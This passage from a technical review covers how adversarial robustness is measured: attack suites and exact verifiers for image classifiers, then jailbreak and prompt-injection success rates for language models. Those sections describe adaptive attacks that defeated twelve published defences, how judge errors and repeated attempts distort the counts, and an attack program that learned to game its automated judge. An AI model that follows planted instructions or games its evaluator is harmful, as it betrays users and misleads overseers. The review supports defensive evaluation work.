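where $p_y$ and $p_w$ are the probabilities of the correct and wrong classes, and $g_y$ and $g_w$ are the slopes of their logits at that pixel. The factors $1-p_y$ and $p_w$ should be equal. Suppose both are $10^{-7}$, with $g_y = 1$ and $g_w = 1.1$. The exact gradient is positive, so the attack should brighten the pixel. But 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so the computer stores $1-p_y$ as $1.19 \times 10^{-7}$. The computed gradient is then negative, and a sign-based attack darkens the pixel.

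The earlier work addresses this problem with a loss called MIFPE, which divides the logits by the gap between the highest and second-highest before computing cross-entropy, and treats that gap as a constant in the gradient. The gap entering the softmax is then always 1, so the probabilities never get close enough to 0 or 1 for the problem to arise. Yu and colleagues report that 100 steps with this loss achieve results comparable to the much longer AutoAttack. In AutoAttack, the rounding affects the cross-entropy attack most directly, since DLR doesn't use the softmax. Avoiding rounding errors can't correct a mistaken objective, though, and MIFPE left the first dummy-class network with 65.14% accuracy, even more than AutoAttack did.

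### A fixed suite or a new attack each time

A fixed suite runs the same search on every network, so nobody can make a defence look better by choosing a convenient step size. A team can also run it without an expert in attacks. Leaderboards that depend on people writing new attacks can end up with few outside evaluations, as RobustML did. A broad set of networks also makes it easier to compare attacks, which researchers had often tested on the same two adversarially trained networks. By 2021, the best two attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network differed by only 0.03 points, too little to show which was better in general.

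The main argument against standard suites is that anyone who designs a defence can see the test in advance. Even without cheating, a research team that tries many ideas and keeps those that score well under AutoAttack will keep some that merely obstruct AutoAttack. An adaptive attack is harder to prepare for, because another researcher designs it after seeing the defence. But the result depends on that researcher's skill, as the re-tests by Tramèr's team showed.

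Automatic methods can reduce the problem but not remove it. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces AutoAttack's hand-picked combination with one that a program assembles from the same attacks. This may find more adversarial examples in the same computing time. But if all the attacks optimize the wrong objective, as they did with dummy classes, combining them differently is unlikely to help.

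How much to trust an AutoAttack score therefore depends on the kind of network. The three leading CIFAR-10 entries in 2021 were all variants of adversarial training, and stronger attacks lowered their scores by at most 0.06 points. Scores fell by about two points for MeanSparse, at least 11 for k-Winners Take All, and between 10 and 29 for the dummy-class networks. For a new way of training an ordinary network, little more than AutoAttack may be needed to get a fairly tight bound. A defence that changes how the network computes or reports its answer also needs testing with an adaptive attack, because its AutoAttack score alone is weak evidence that it is more robust than networks with lower scores.

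## Comparing attack counts with exact answers and proofs

An AutoAttack score is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and running more attacks can't show how far it is from the true value. For some networks, researchers can compute the true value with a complete verifier, a program that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example within the budget for each input or proves that none exists. Running this verifier on a network that researchers have already attacked shows how many adversarial examples the attack missed.

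### Turning a network into constraints

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built a complete verifier for networks with ReLU units. Apart from the ReLUs, every operation in these networks is linear and therefore easy for a solver. For a ReLU with input $x$ and output $y = \max(x, 0)$, the verifier first works out limits $l \leq x \leq u$ that hold for every allowed change to the image. If $l \geq 0$, the unit always passes its input on, and if $u \leq 0$, it always outputs zero. In both cases, the unit is linear over the whole budget. If $l$ is negative and $u$ is positive, the verifier adds an on/off variable $a$ and four inequalities:

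$$y \leq x - l(1-a), \quad y \geq x, \quad y \leq u\,a, \quad y \geq 0, \quad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

Take $l = -1$ and $u = 3$. With $a = 0$, the last two inequalities force $y$ to be 0, so $y \geq x$ allows only inputs of 0 or less. With $a = 1$, the first two force $y = x$. The inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

The verifier then requires every pixel to stay within ε of its original value and some wrong class to have a higher logit than the correct one. It passes all of this to a mixed-integer solver, a program for linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Any solution the solver finds is an adversarial example, and a proof that none exists is a certificate. The solver doesn't follow the gradient of a loss, so it can't get stuck in a local minimum as PGD can.

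With $n$ on/off variables there are up to $2^n$ combinations, so the verifier uses as few variables as it can. One MNIST network in the study has 4,804 ReLUs, but at ε = 0.1 only about 121 of them, on average, could switch between on and off. The verifier also drops any wrong class whose highest possible logit is below another class's lowest. For more than 95% of the test images, the solver reached an answer without trying different settings of any variable. The average time was 3.5 seconds per image.

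This depends on having tight limits $l$ and $u$. The fastest method, interval arithmetic, goes through the network layer by layer and treats the inputs to each layer as if they varied independently, so the limits can be too loose to be useful. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) gives the example of a small random network in which one output could only lie between 1.81 and 1.85, but interval arithmetic gave limits of −11.68 and 13.47. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and use a slower, tighter method only where it could still determine whether a unit switches.

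### Certificates from a larger set of outputs

An incomplete verifier avoids the search over on/off settings by allowing the network more outputs than it can produce. Wong and Kolter replace each switching ReLU with a looser set of linear constraints, which has the same effect as letting $a$ take any value between 0 and 1. In the example above, an input of 0 could then produce any output from 0 to 0.75, although the real unit outputs 0. If no wrong class can win even with the extra outputs, the image is certified to have no adversarial example. If a wrong class can win, the winning output may be one that the network can't produce, so whether the image has an adversarial example remains unknown.

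Counting every image without a certificate as an error gives an upper bound on the adversarial error, while an attack gives a lower bound:

$$\text{error found by an attack} \;\leq\; \text{true adversarial error} \;\leq\; \text{share of images without a certificate}$$

The two bounds are close only on some networks. For an ordinary MNIST network at ε = 0.1, the error under PGD was 81.68%, and Wong and Kolter's method couldn't certify any images. But their method needs little enough computation to use during training, so they also trained networks to make the certificates succeed. On MNIST, this narrowed the range for the true error to between 4.11% and 5.82%. On a dataset for recognising human activities, the range was 21.52% to 21.90%, so a better attack could raise the measured error by at most 0.38 percentage points. On street-view photographs of house numbers, the range was wider, at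 33.74% to 40.67%.

Incomplete verifiers also give loose distances when a network wasn't trained for them. On small, ordinary MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified L∞ distance was less than half the true minimum adversarial distance. A network that withstood changes of 0.1 would be certified only up to about 0.05.

### How many adversarial examples PGD missed

In the 2019 revision of their paper, Tjeng and colleagues reported exact results for one MNIST network design, trained separately with Wong and Kolter's method for each of four L∞ budgets. The complete verifier determined whether each of the 10,000 test images had an adversarial example within the budget.

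| Budget ε | Error on clean images | Adversarial error found by PGD | Exact adversarial error | Upper bound from the earlier certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

In the last row, PGD gives a robust accuracy of 60.78%, almost 10 points above the true value of 51.02%. The earlier certificates guarantee 37.51%, which is 13.5 points below the true value.

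PGD missed 27 vulnerable images at ε = 0.1 and 976 at ε = 0.4. These were 11% and 43% of the correctly classified images that had adversarial examples. At ε = 0.4, the network misclassified 2,613 images without any attack, and 2,285 of the other 7,387 had adversarial examples. PGD's attack success rate on those 7,387 images was 17.7%, while a perfect attack would have reached 30.9%.

The paper doesn't state how many steps or restarts PGD used for these figures. A longer run might have found more adversarial examples, so the gap shows only how many one PGD evaluation missed, and the best attacks might miss fewer.

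Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by their exact minimum adversarial distance and ran PGD once on each, from a random starting point. PGD was very successful when the minimum distance was small, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached the budget ε. This is probably because only a small part of the allowed region is adversarial when the nearest adversarial example is almost at its edge, and few starting points lead there. PGD also did worse on the networks trained for larger budgets, even for images with the same minimum distance.

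The team points out that someone could exploit this weakness by training a network to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the budget. The network would look robust under PGD but still be vulnerable.

### Rankings and time limits

Exact answers can settle which of two networks is more robust, but only if the verifier finishes. At ε = 0.1, PGD found an error of 4.10% for an MNIST network trained against PGD and 4.11% for a network of the same design trained for certificates. The exact error of the certificate-trained network is 4.38%. For the PGD-trained network, the verifier hit its 20-minute limit on 300 images and left them undecided, so that network's error could be anywhere from 4.21% to 7.21%. It is the more robust of the two only if fewer than 17 of those images have adversarial examples.

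Certificates from an incomplete verifier can also give the wrong ranking. At ε = 0.3, the earlier certificates gave upper bounds on the error of 35.03% for the 4,804-unit network and 41.98% for one ten times larger, so the smaller network looked more robust. The complete verifier found an error of exactly 25.79% for the smaller network and between 24.12% and 24.19% for the larger one. The larger network was therefore more robust, consistent with the PGD ranking, but its certificates were looser.

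A network's size does not reliably predict how hard it is to verify. One MNIST network had only 500 ReLUs, but the verifier ran out of time on 16% of the images, so the true error could be anywhere from 14.36% to 30.81%. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, the verifier ran out of time on only 0.31% of images. It could usually rule out seven of the nine wrong classes for the CIFAR-10 network before calling the solver, but none for the MNIST network. The trade-off was low accuracy, as the CIFAR-10 network classified only 27% of clean images correctly and had a robust accuracy between 22.4% and 22.7% at 8/255.

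Small changes to a network can also make it easier to verify without making it more robust. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80% of the weights in the first layer of the 500-unit network to zero, along with 25% of those in the second. The error on clean images hardly changed (from 4.18% to 4.22%), and the lower bound on adversarial error rose slightly, from 14.36% to 15.03%. The upper bound fell from 30.81% to 18.26%, mostly because the verifier finished on more images.

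A complete verifier that runs out of time can find fewer adversarial examples than an attack. When the team replaced its commercial solver with GLPK, a free one, the verifier found adversarial examples for 3.50% of images on the network where PGD had found them for 4.11%. Verifiers have become faster since 2019, but they still leave some images undecided if the time limit is too short, so a certified score should come with the number of timeouts.

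### How close Carlini and Wagner's attack comes to the minimum

Researchers can also use exact answers to check the distances that an attack finds. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compares the Carlini and Wagner attack with Reluplex, a complete verifier that Tjeng's team later found to be 100 to 1,000 times slower than its own. Because Reluplex was so slow, the paper uses a very small MNIST network, with 24 units per layer and 97% accuracy on clean images. It tests an ordinary version of the network and one trained against PGD.

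They took ten images and tried to turn each into all nine wrong digits, which made 90 runs for each network and distance metric. Each run started from the distance the Carlini and Wagner attack had reached. Reluplex then determined whether a closer adversarial example existed, and a binary search narrowed the minimum distance to within 0.001.

| Network | Distance | Runs that finished | Mean distance found by the attack | Mean proven minimum | Average gap |
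|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Trained against PGD | L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 34.9% |
| Trained against PGD | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The last column averages the gaps from each run, so it differs from the gap between the two means. The team draws no conclusion from the row with six finished runs.

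For L∞, the attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average, on both networks. But in many runs, the true minimum was 30% or 40% lower than the attack's distance, and for one image of a 9 on the PGD-trained network, the gap ranged from 21% to 47% depending on the target digit. Gradient descent had first moved away from the nearest adversarial example and then settled in a worse local minimum. Starting with a small step towards the nearest example fixed this, but an attacker doesn't know that direction, and random steps didn't help much.

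The timeouts make the average less certain. On the ordinary network under L∞, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 in the runs that finished and 0.063 over all 90, so the 52 unfinished runs must have averaged about 0.078, nearly twice the mean of the finished ones. The 12% gap comes only from the finished runs, which had shorter distances on average, and the gap in the unfinished runs is unknown.

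A 12% error in the distance changes a count of adversarial examples only if the minimum distance is close to the budget. If an image's minimum is 0.05 and the attack finds 0.056, the image still counts as vulnerable at ε = 0.1, but if the minimum is 0.095 and the attack finds 0.106, the image wrongly counts as robust. PGD's misses were also concentrated among images whose minimum was close to the budget.

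The experiment also tested adversarial training. In 35 of the L∞ runs, Reluplex finished on both networks, and the mean proven minimum distance rose about 4.2 times, from 0.039 on the ordinary network to 0.165 on the one trained against PGD. The attack's own distances rose 4.3 times, from 0.042 to 0.18, so they gave an almost correct measure of the improvement. Carlini, Katz and colleagues believed this was the first proof that a defence not designed for proofs had increased robustness. But in seven of the 35 runs, the minimum distance was shorter after adversarial training, by 12.8% on average.

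The 12% figure shouldn't be applied to other networks. The Carlini and Wagner attack missed most of the adversarial examples on the larger MNIST network that Croce, Rauber and Hein attacked under an L2 budget.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing changes the classifier to give certificates for networks that are too large for a complete verifier. The smoothed classifier runs the original network on many copies of the image, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel, and returns the most common answer.

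Suppose the original network gives a noisy copy the label "cat" with probability $p$. Moving the image by an L2 distance $d$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $d$. Whatever the network looks like inside, this shift can lower the probability of "cat" to no less than

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The worst case is a network whose class boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. "Cat" remains the most common answer as long as this probability stays above one half, so the label can't change within the radius

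$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.5, a probability of 90% gives a radius of 0.64, and 99% gives 1.16.

$p$ has to be estimated from samples, but the sampling error can be bounded. If the network labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "cat", then $p$ is at least 99.3%, at 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 1.23. If all of 100,000 copies agree, the radius is 1.9. The certificate therefore has a small, chosen chance of being wrong. It doesn't depend on the network's gradients, so gradient masking has no effect on it.

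The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so the original network may still have adversarial examples very close to the image. The smoothed classifier may also be less accurate on clean images, because noise hides detail. The certificate is for L2 distance, and an L∞ change of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an L2 length of up to 1.74. To certify that radius with this formula at σ = 0.5, the network would have to classify about 99.975% of noisy copies as "cat". An image that isn't certified up to ε may still be robust, so the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right and certifies up to ε is a lower bound on its robust accuracy.

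### CLEVER, an estimate of a lower bound

The CLEVER score also uses random samples, but it doesn't produce a certificate. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted a measure of robustness that depends on no particular attack and works on ImageNet networks. They start from a valid bound. Let $g(x)$ be the correct class's logit minus a wrong class's logit, and let $L$ be the largest gradient of $g$ anywhere within a radius $R$ of the image $x_0$. The lead can't shrink faster than $L$ per unit of distance, so no change shorter than

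$$\min\left(\frac{g(x_0)}{L},\ R\right)$$

can make the wrong class overtake the correct one. If the lead is 3 and the gradient never exceeds 6, any such adversarial example is at least 0.5 away.

$L$ is hard to find because the gradient may be largest at a point that nobody has checked. CLEVER draws 500 batches of 1,024 random points around the image and keeps the largest gradient from each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a highest possible value, to these 500 values and uses the estimate of that maximum as $L$.

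Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample adds a staircase function that rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels before passing it to an ordinary network. The network is about as easy to fool as before, but its gradient is zero at almost every point. CLEVER therefore estimates $L$ as zero and gives the network the highest possible score. CLEVER is meant only for functions without jumps, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with very steep ramps. If the ramps take up a trillionth of each step, 512,000 random samples of an MNIST image will almost certainly miss all of them.

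He also argued that rounding inside a computer can unintentionally flatten gradients in the same way. The score doesn't show when this happens, so a user can't tell a robust network from a failed estimate.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) replied that CLEVER is a white-box tool for people who know the network's design. It uses logits, which avoids the vanishing gradients of the softmax, and the paper proposed using BPDA to skip a staircase layer on the backward pass. This was tested on an ImageNet network with two such layers, one that reduces the number of colour levels and one that applies JPEG compression. For random target classes, the mean score fell from 0.356 without a layer to 0.262 with the first and 0.278 with the second, so masking the gradients no longer raised the score.

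The reply deals with a staircase that the user knows about, but not with failures that nobody notices, and it doesn't turn the estimate into a bound. Many scores in the original results were too high to be lower bounds. On Inception v3, the Carlini and Wagner attack found an adversarial example at a smaller distance than the L2 score for 25% of images with the least likely target, 23% with a random target and 15% with the most likely wrong class. Weng and colleagues note that the differences were fairly small. On one small CIFAR-10 network, however, the average score for the most likely wrong class was 0.599, more than twice the attack's average distance of 0.262. Other scores may also have been too high without anyone noticing, if the attack didn't find the nearest adversarial example.

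CLEVER can be useful as a rough comparison that needs no attack. Its scores were higher for defensively distilled networks than for ordinary ones, and on CIFAR-10 the attack's distances were also larger. But a high score can't replace a certificate, because CLEVER estimates a maximum from samples, and without further knowledge of the network, the samples put no limit on how much higher the true maximum is. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by estimating a probability, and the error of such an estimate has a known limit for any network.

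### Counting the adversarial share of a region

The counts so far record only whether each image has an adversarial example within the budget. Another way of counting is to measure how much of the allowed region around an image is adversarial:

$$V(x) = \Pr_{\delta}\left[C(x+\delta) \neq y\right]$$

where the change δ is drawn at random from the budget, usually with every allowed change equally likely. Two images can both count as vulnerable even if one change in ten fools the network at the first image and one in a trillion at the second. $V$ shows the difference, which matters if the changes come from a noisy camera instead of an attacker.

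The two measures can differ enormously. Suppose a linear model has 784 inputs of equal weight, and the correct class leads by half of what the full L∞ budget can remove. An attacker needs only half the budget to change the label, but random noise within the full budget changes it less than once in $10^{100}$ tries.

Ordinary sampling can't measure such small shares. If 1,000 random changes all fail to fool the network, the experiment shows only that $V$ is below about 0.3% at 95% confidence. Webb and colleagues developed statistical estimates for rarer cases. One way to estimate them is to split the rare event into stages. If a tenth of random changes cut the correct class's lead to some level, a tenth of those cut it further, and so on for nine stages until the label changes, the share is $10^{-9}$. Marzari and colleagues worked on computing the share exactly. This is harder than complete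 verification, because a verifier can stop at the first adversarial example, while an exact count has to account for the whole region.

Tjeng and colleagues point out that PGD's chance of success with one random start is the share of the region from which the search leads to an adversarial example. This share can be large even when almost none of the region is adversarial, and in that case gradient attacks succeed where random noise fails.

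## Attack success rates for language models

Researchers rarely have exact measurements of a large language model's robustness to check their attacks against, so they rely almost entirely on counting successful attacks. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model answer a harmful request that its developer wants it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone plants an instruction in material, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads while working for somebody else. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, or of planted instructions that it follows.

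Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name "attack success rate" is misleading, because the rate usually counts the attacker's goals rather than individual attacks. If an attacker tries 50 wordings of one harmful request and one works, most papers record a success for that request, even though only 2% of the attempts succeeded.

### What carries over from images

If a model follows a planted instruction to send an email, that still proves an attacker can make it do so under those conditions, whereas a failed attack shows only that the wordings tried so far didn't work.

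The perturbation budget doesn't apply to language models, because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure the distance between two texts, and a jailbreak may rewrite the request completely as long as the answer serves the same purpose. The threat model therefore has to limit other things, such as access to the model, computing time and the number of attempts.

Text is also discrete, so an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel value, and changing one word can shift the model's behaviour unpredictably. This makes gradient attacks, which broke many image defences, unreliable on text. Failed attacks are therefore even weaker evidence of robustness for language models than for image models.

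Most language models generate text partly at random, so the same adversarial prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. Each goal therefore has a probability of success rather than a fixed result. Someone also has to decide whether an answer counts as harmful, whereas checking an image attack only requires comparing two labels.

The list of goals can be faulty too. Chouldechova's team examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study. Between 31% and 52% of them, depending on the model, had succeeded in that study without any attack. Of the ten requests about political activities, the team judged that one would clearly break the policy in question if answered, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Answering an allowed request isn't a failure, just as a network isn't wrong to change its answer when an attack has changed an image's true label.

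### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using either a fixed set of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs with little computing time. Nasr's team chose and tuned an attack for each defence, as earlier researchers had done for image defences. They used gradient descent, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model proposes and revises texts, and human testers.

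| Type of defence | Defences | Success rate under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more for all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Filters for suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90%, 94%, 90%, 71% |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | over 80%, 95% |

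The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task the attacker wanted it to do. The 95% for MELON is for an attacker who knows the defence in full. Without that knowledge, the search reached 76%. The tests used different benchmarks, so the rates can't be used to rank the defences.

The fixed attacks were sometimes too weak to show whether a defence helped. Against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, they succeeded on 0% of prompt injection goals, both with every defence and without one. The adaptive search, with up to 800 queries per goal, reached 75% without a defence and between 47% and 81% with one. Testing a defence only on this model with the fixed attacks would have suggested perfect protection, with no evidence that the defence contributed to it.

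Nasr and colleagues conclude that the defences based on extra instructions add no robustness. Their results support this for three of the four models they tested. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the success rate from 75% to 47%, which may be a real but limited gain. But they ran the search only once per goal, and they warn that its results vary a lot between runs.

More than 500 people took part in the human test, a competition with \$20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that allowed a direct comparison, the fixed attack succeeded in none, the adaptive search in 69%, and the human testers, taken together, in all of them. This shows that all 29 scenarios were vulnerable, but not that a typical person could have broken them. Three participants tried every scenario. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the adaptive search.

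Nasr's team tested twelve defences but left out systems that fix their plan of action before reading any untrusted material, because a planted instruction can't change that plan and the attack would fail by design in most of the scenarios. This argument resembles a certificate more than a count of failures, but such systems can handle only a limited range of tasks.

### Errors by the judge

Most studies use another language model as the judge of whether an attack succeeded. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate of the attack, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With one attempt per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected measured rate as

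$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\alpha)$$

If the judge never counts a failure as a success, the measured rate can only be too low on average, as with images. Otherwise it can be too high. Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of goals, and the judge recognises 90% of successes but also counts 5% of failures as successes. The expected measurement is 0.9% + 4.95%, or 5.85%, almost six times the true rate. Missed attacks still make a model look safer than it is, but the score alone doesn't show whether they outweigh the false successes. The one-sided bound therefore holds only if someone has ruled out false successes.

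Repeated attempts increase the effect of a judge's errors. If those errors were independent, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would record a success on 63% of goals after 100 attempts each, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

Researchers who know both error rates can correct for them:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

In the example, this recovers the 1%. But when successes are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the judge's estimated FPR. If the FPR were 5.5% and the researchers believed it was 5%, they would get about 1.6%.

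A comparison of two models can be unfair even when the same judge scores both. Chouldechova's team describes two models with the same true success rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge could still report 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on their answers. One study found a real case in which judges often misclassified a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, as harmful.

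Real judges disagree widely. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked three Anthropic models and had five judge models from different companies re-examine 6,840 answers that a first scorer had flagged as successes. Four of the judges called between 58.3% and 66.5% of the answers harmful, while the fifth called only 20.0% harmful. Franco counted a success only if at least four judges agreed. In one set of attacks, 93.8% of the flagged answers passed this test. In another, only 15.5% passed, so relying on the first scorer would have inflated the count more than sixfold.

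This strict rule removes many false successes and probably moves the count back towards a lower bound on vulnerability. It can't add successes that the first scorer missed. The example of the 80% accurate judge shows that using the same panel for all three models doesn't ensure that the gaps between them are sound, although Franco argues that it does.

Nasr's team checked its successes by hand after finding that automated judges could be fooled and that one attack program had learned to earn high scores without meaningful success. Human labels are imperfect too. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) uses them to test automated judges, and in one of its two datasets the agreement between human labellers was 0.823, where 1 would be perfect. Some of a judge's apparent errors may therefore be cases on which people disagree.

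### How often an attacker may try

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about an 86.5% chance of succeeding at least once. A success rate that looks negligible for one attempt can therefore be very high over many.

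Real attempts aren't independent, mainly because some goals are much easier than others. Suppose the 0.2% is an average over many goals, and the attack works 10% of the time on 2% of them and never on the rest. A thousand attempts on each goal would then break almost exactly 2% of the goals, rather than the 86.5% the formula gives. As long as attempts on the same goal are independent, differences in difficulty can only make the result lower than the formula gives for the average rate.

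*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured this dependence on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, by running the same attack twice, independently, on 100 harmful requests. The attack succeeded on 74% of requests. If the two runs' successes had been uncorrelated, at least one run would have succeeded on 93% of requests. Their correlation was 0.62, which lowers that figure to about 81%.

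Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An adaptive attacker learns from each failure, so the hundredth attempt may be more likely to succeed than the first. But the operator of a service may notice the failures and block the account. The formula covers neither case, so extrapolating from a single-attempt rate can't replace measuring repeated attempts.

### Results by number of attempts in 2026

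Some developers now publish such measurements in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports prompt injection results after one, ten and fifteen attempts on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, and after 200 attempts per scenario in a coding test. An older Gray Swan benchmark, which Anthropic has since retired, measured up to 100 attempts. On that benchmark, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.7% for a single strong attack, 33.6% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The last column of the table applies the formula for independent attempts to the single-attempt rate.

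| Model and test | Per attempt | At least one success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |
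| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 23 of 40 scenarios within 200 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios within 200 | 27 of 40 |

The measured figure is lower than the independent one in every row, and the gap is usually widest where the number of attempts is large. The most extreme case is a test in which Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. About 0.54% of attempts succeeded, and all the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios. If every scenario had the same number of attempts, the success rate in that scenario was about 7.6%.

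Opus 5 is harder to attack than Opus 4.8 by either count. But the newer Gray Swan benchmark uses 1,130 fixed attacks chosen because they had worked on several models, so the 2.0% doesn't measure how often an attacker who adapts to Opus 5 would succeed. In the coding test, an automated attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios with earlier models before it attacked the new one. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security.

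The same system card reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios with the product's safeguards switched on, which led to the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* in The Decoder. If the scenarios were a random sample, zero out of 129 would put the success rate for that attacker below about 2.3%, at 95% confidence, but would set no limit on the rate for a different attacker.

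Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it includes. But when tested as an agent without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its own user less often than the other models tested. Resistance to planted instructions and refusal of harmful requests are counted separately, and one can improve while the other gets worse.

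In documents available by mid-2026, VentureBeat found results by number of attempts for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, a single score against known attacks for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and no published prompt injection test for Google's Gemini 3 models. A single score doesn't show how quickly the risk grows with further attempts.

### Comparing rates from different studies

Chouldechova and colleagues trace one jailbreak's high success rate to the number of attempts it made. Huang and colleagues reported that their new jailbreak succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2, a 2023 model, compared with 31% for an established attack. The new method collected 392 answers to each request and kept the one that a scoring model rated most harmful, while the older attack collected only one. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time.

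When Chouldechova's team repeated part of the experiment, the average success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at most settings. Making the model's choice of words more random hardly changed that average, but it raised the best-of-49 rate because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

The team also took the harmful requests from another study and sent each one 50 times to a smaller version of Llama 2, without any jailbreak and with sampling set to be very random. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in that other study had scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a new attack is of little use if it works no better than repeating the plain request.

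Papers also tend to report each attack at its best settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that these results may not be comparable, because some attacks depend much more on their settings than others. Papers seldom publish which requests each version of an attack succeeded on, so readers can't calculate the share of requests on which at least one version succeeded. That share is the language-model counterpart of the bundled error rate that Goodfellow recommended for images.

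The success rate also depends on which requests are counted. In Franco's study, one automated search succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of requests to another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5. Among requests that got a reply, the rates were 10.1% and 9.7%, so the models seem to have been about equally easy to mislead once they answered. Most of the difference in the overall rates came from requests that Fable 5 did not reply to. No reply is as safe for the user as a refusal, so the overall rates are the better measure of protection.

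Even the ranking of models can depend on the form of the attack. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single messages and with whole conversations. Single messages succeeded more often against Amazon's Nova Micro (64.9%) than against Google's Gemini 3 Pro (18.1%), but conversations succeeded more often against Gemini 3 Pro (73.3%) than against Nova Micro (30.9%).

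### What a stated budget is worth

Developers can reply that no real attacker has unlimited attempts, and that a success rate at a stated budget describes attackers with that budget. This fixed-attacker reading of a success rate is persuasive for prompt injection. Anthropic calls its test conditions deliberately permissive because the attacker can practise on the test scenarios and try many times. In practice, someone who plants an instruction usually doesn't know which system will read it, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

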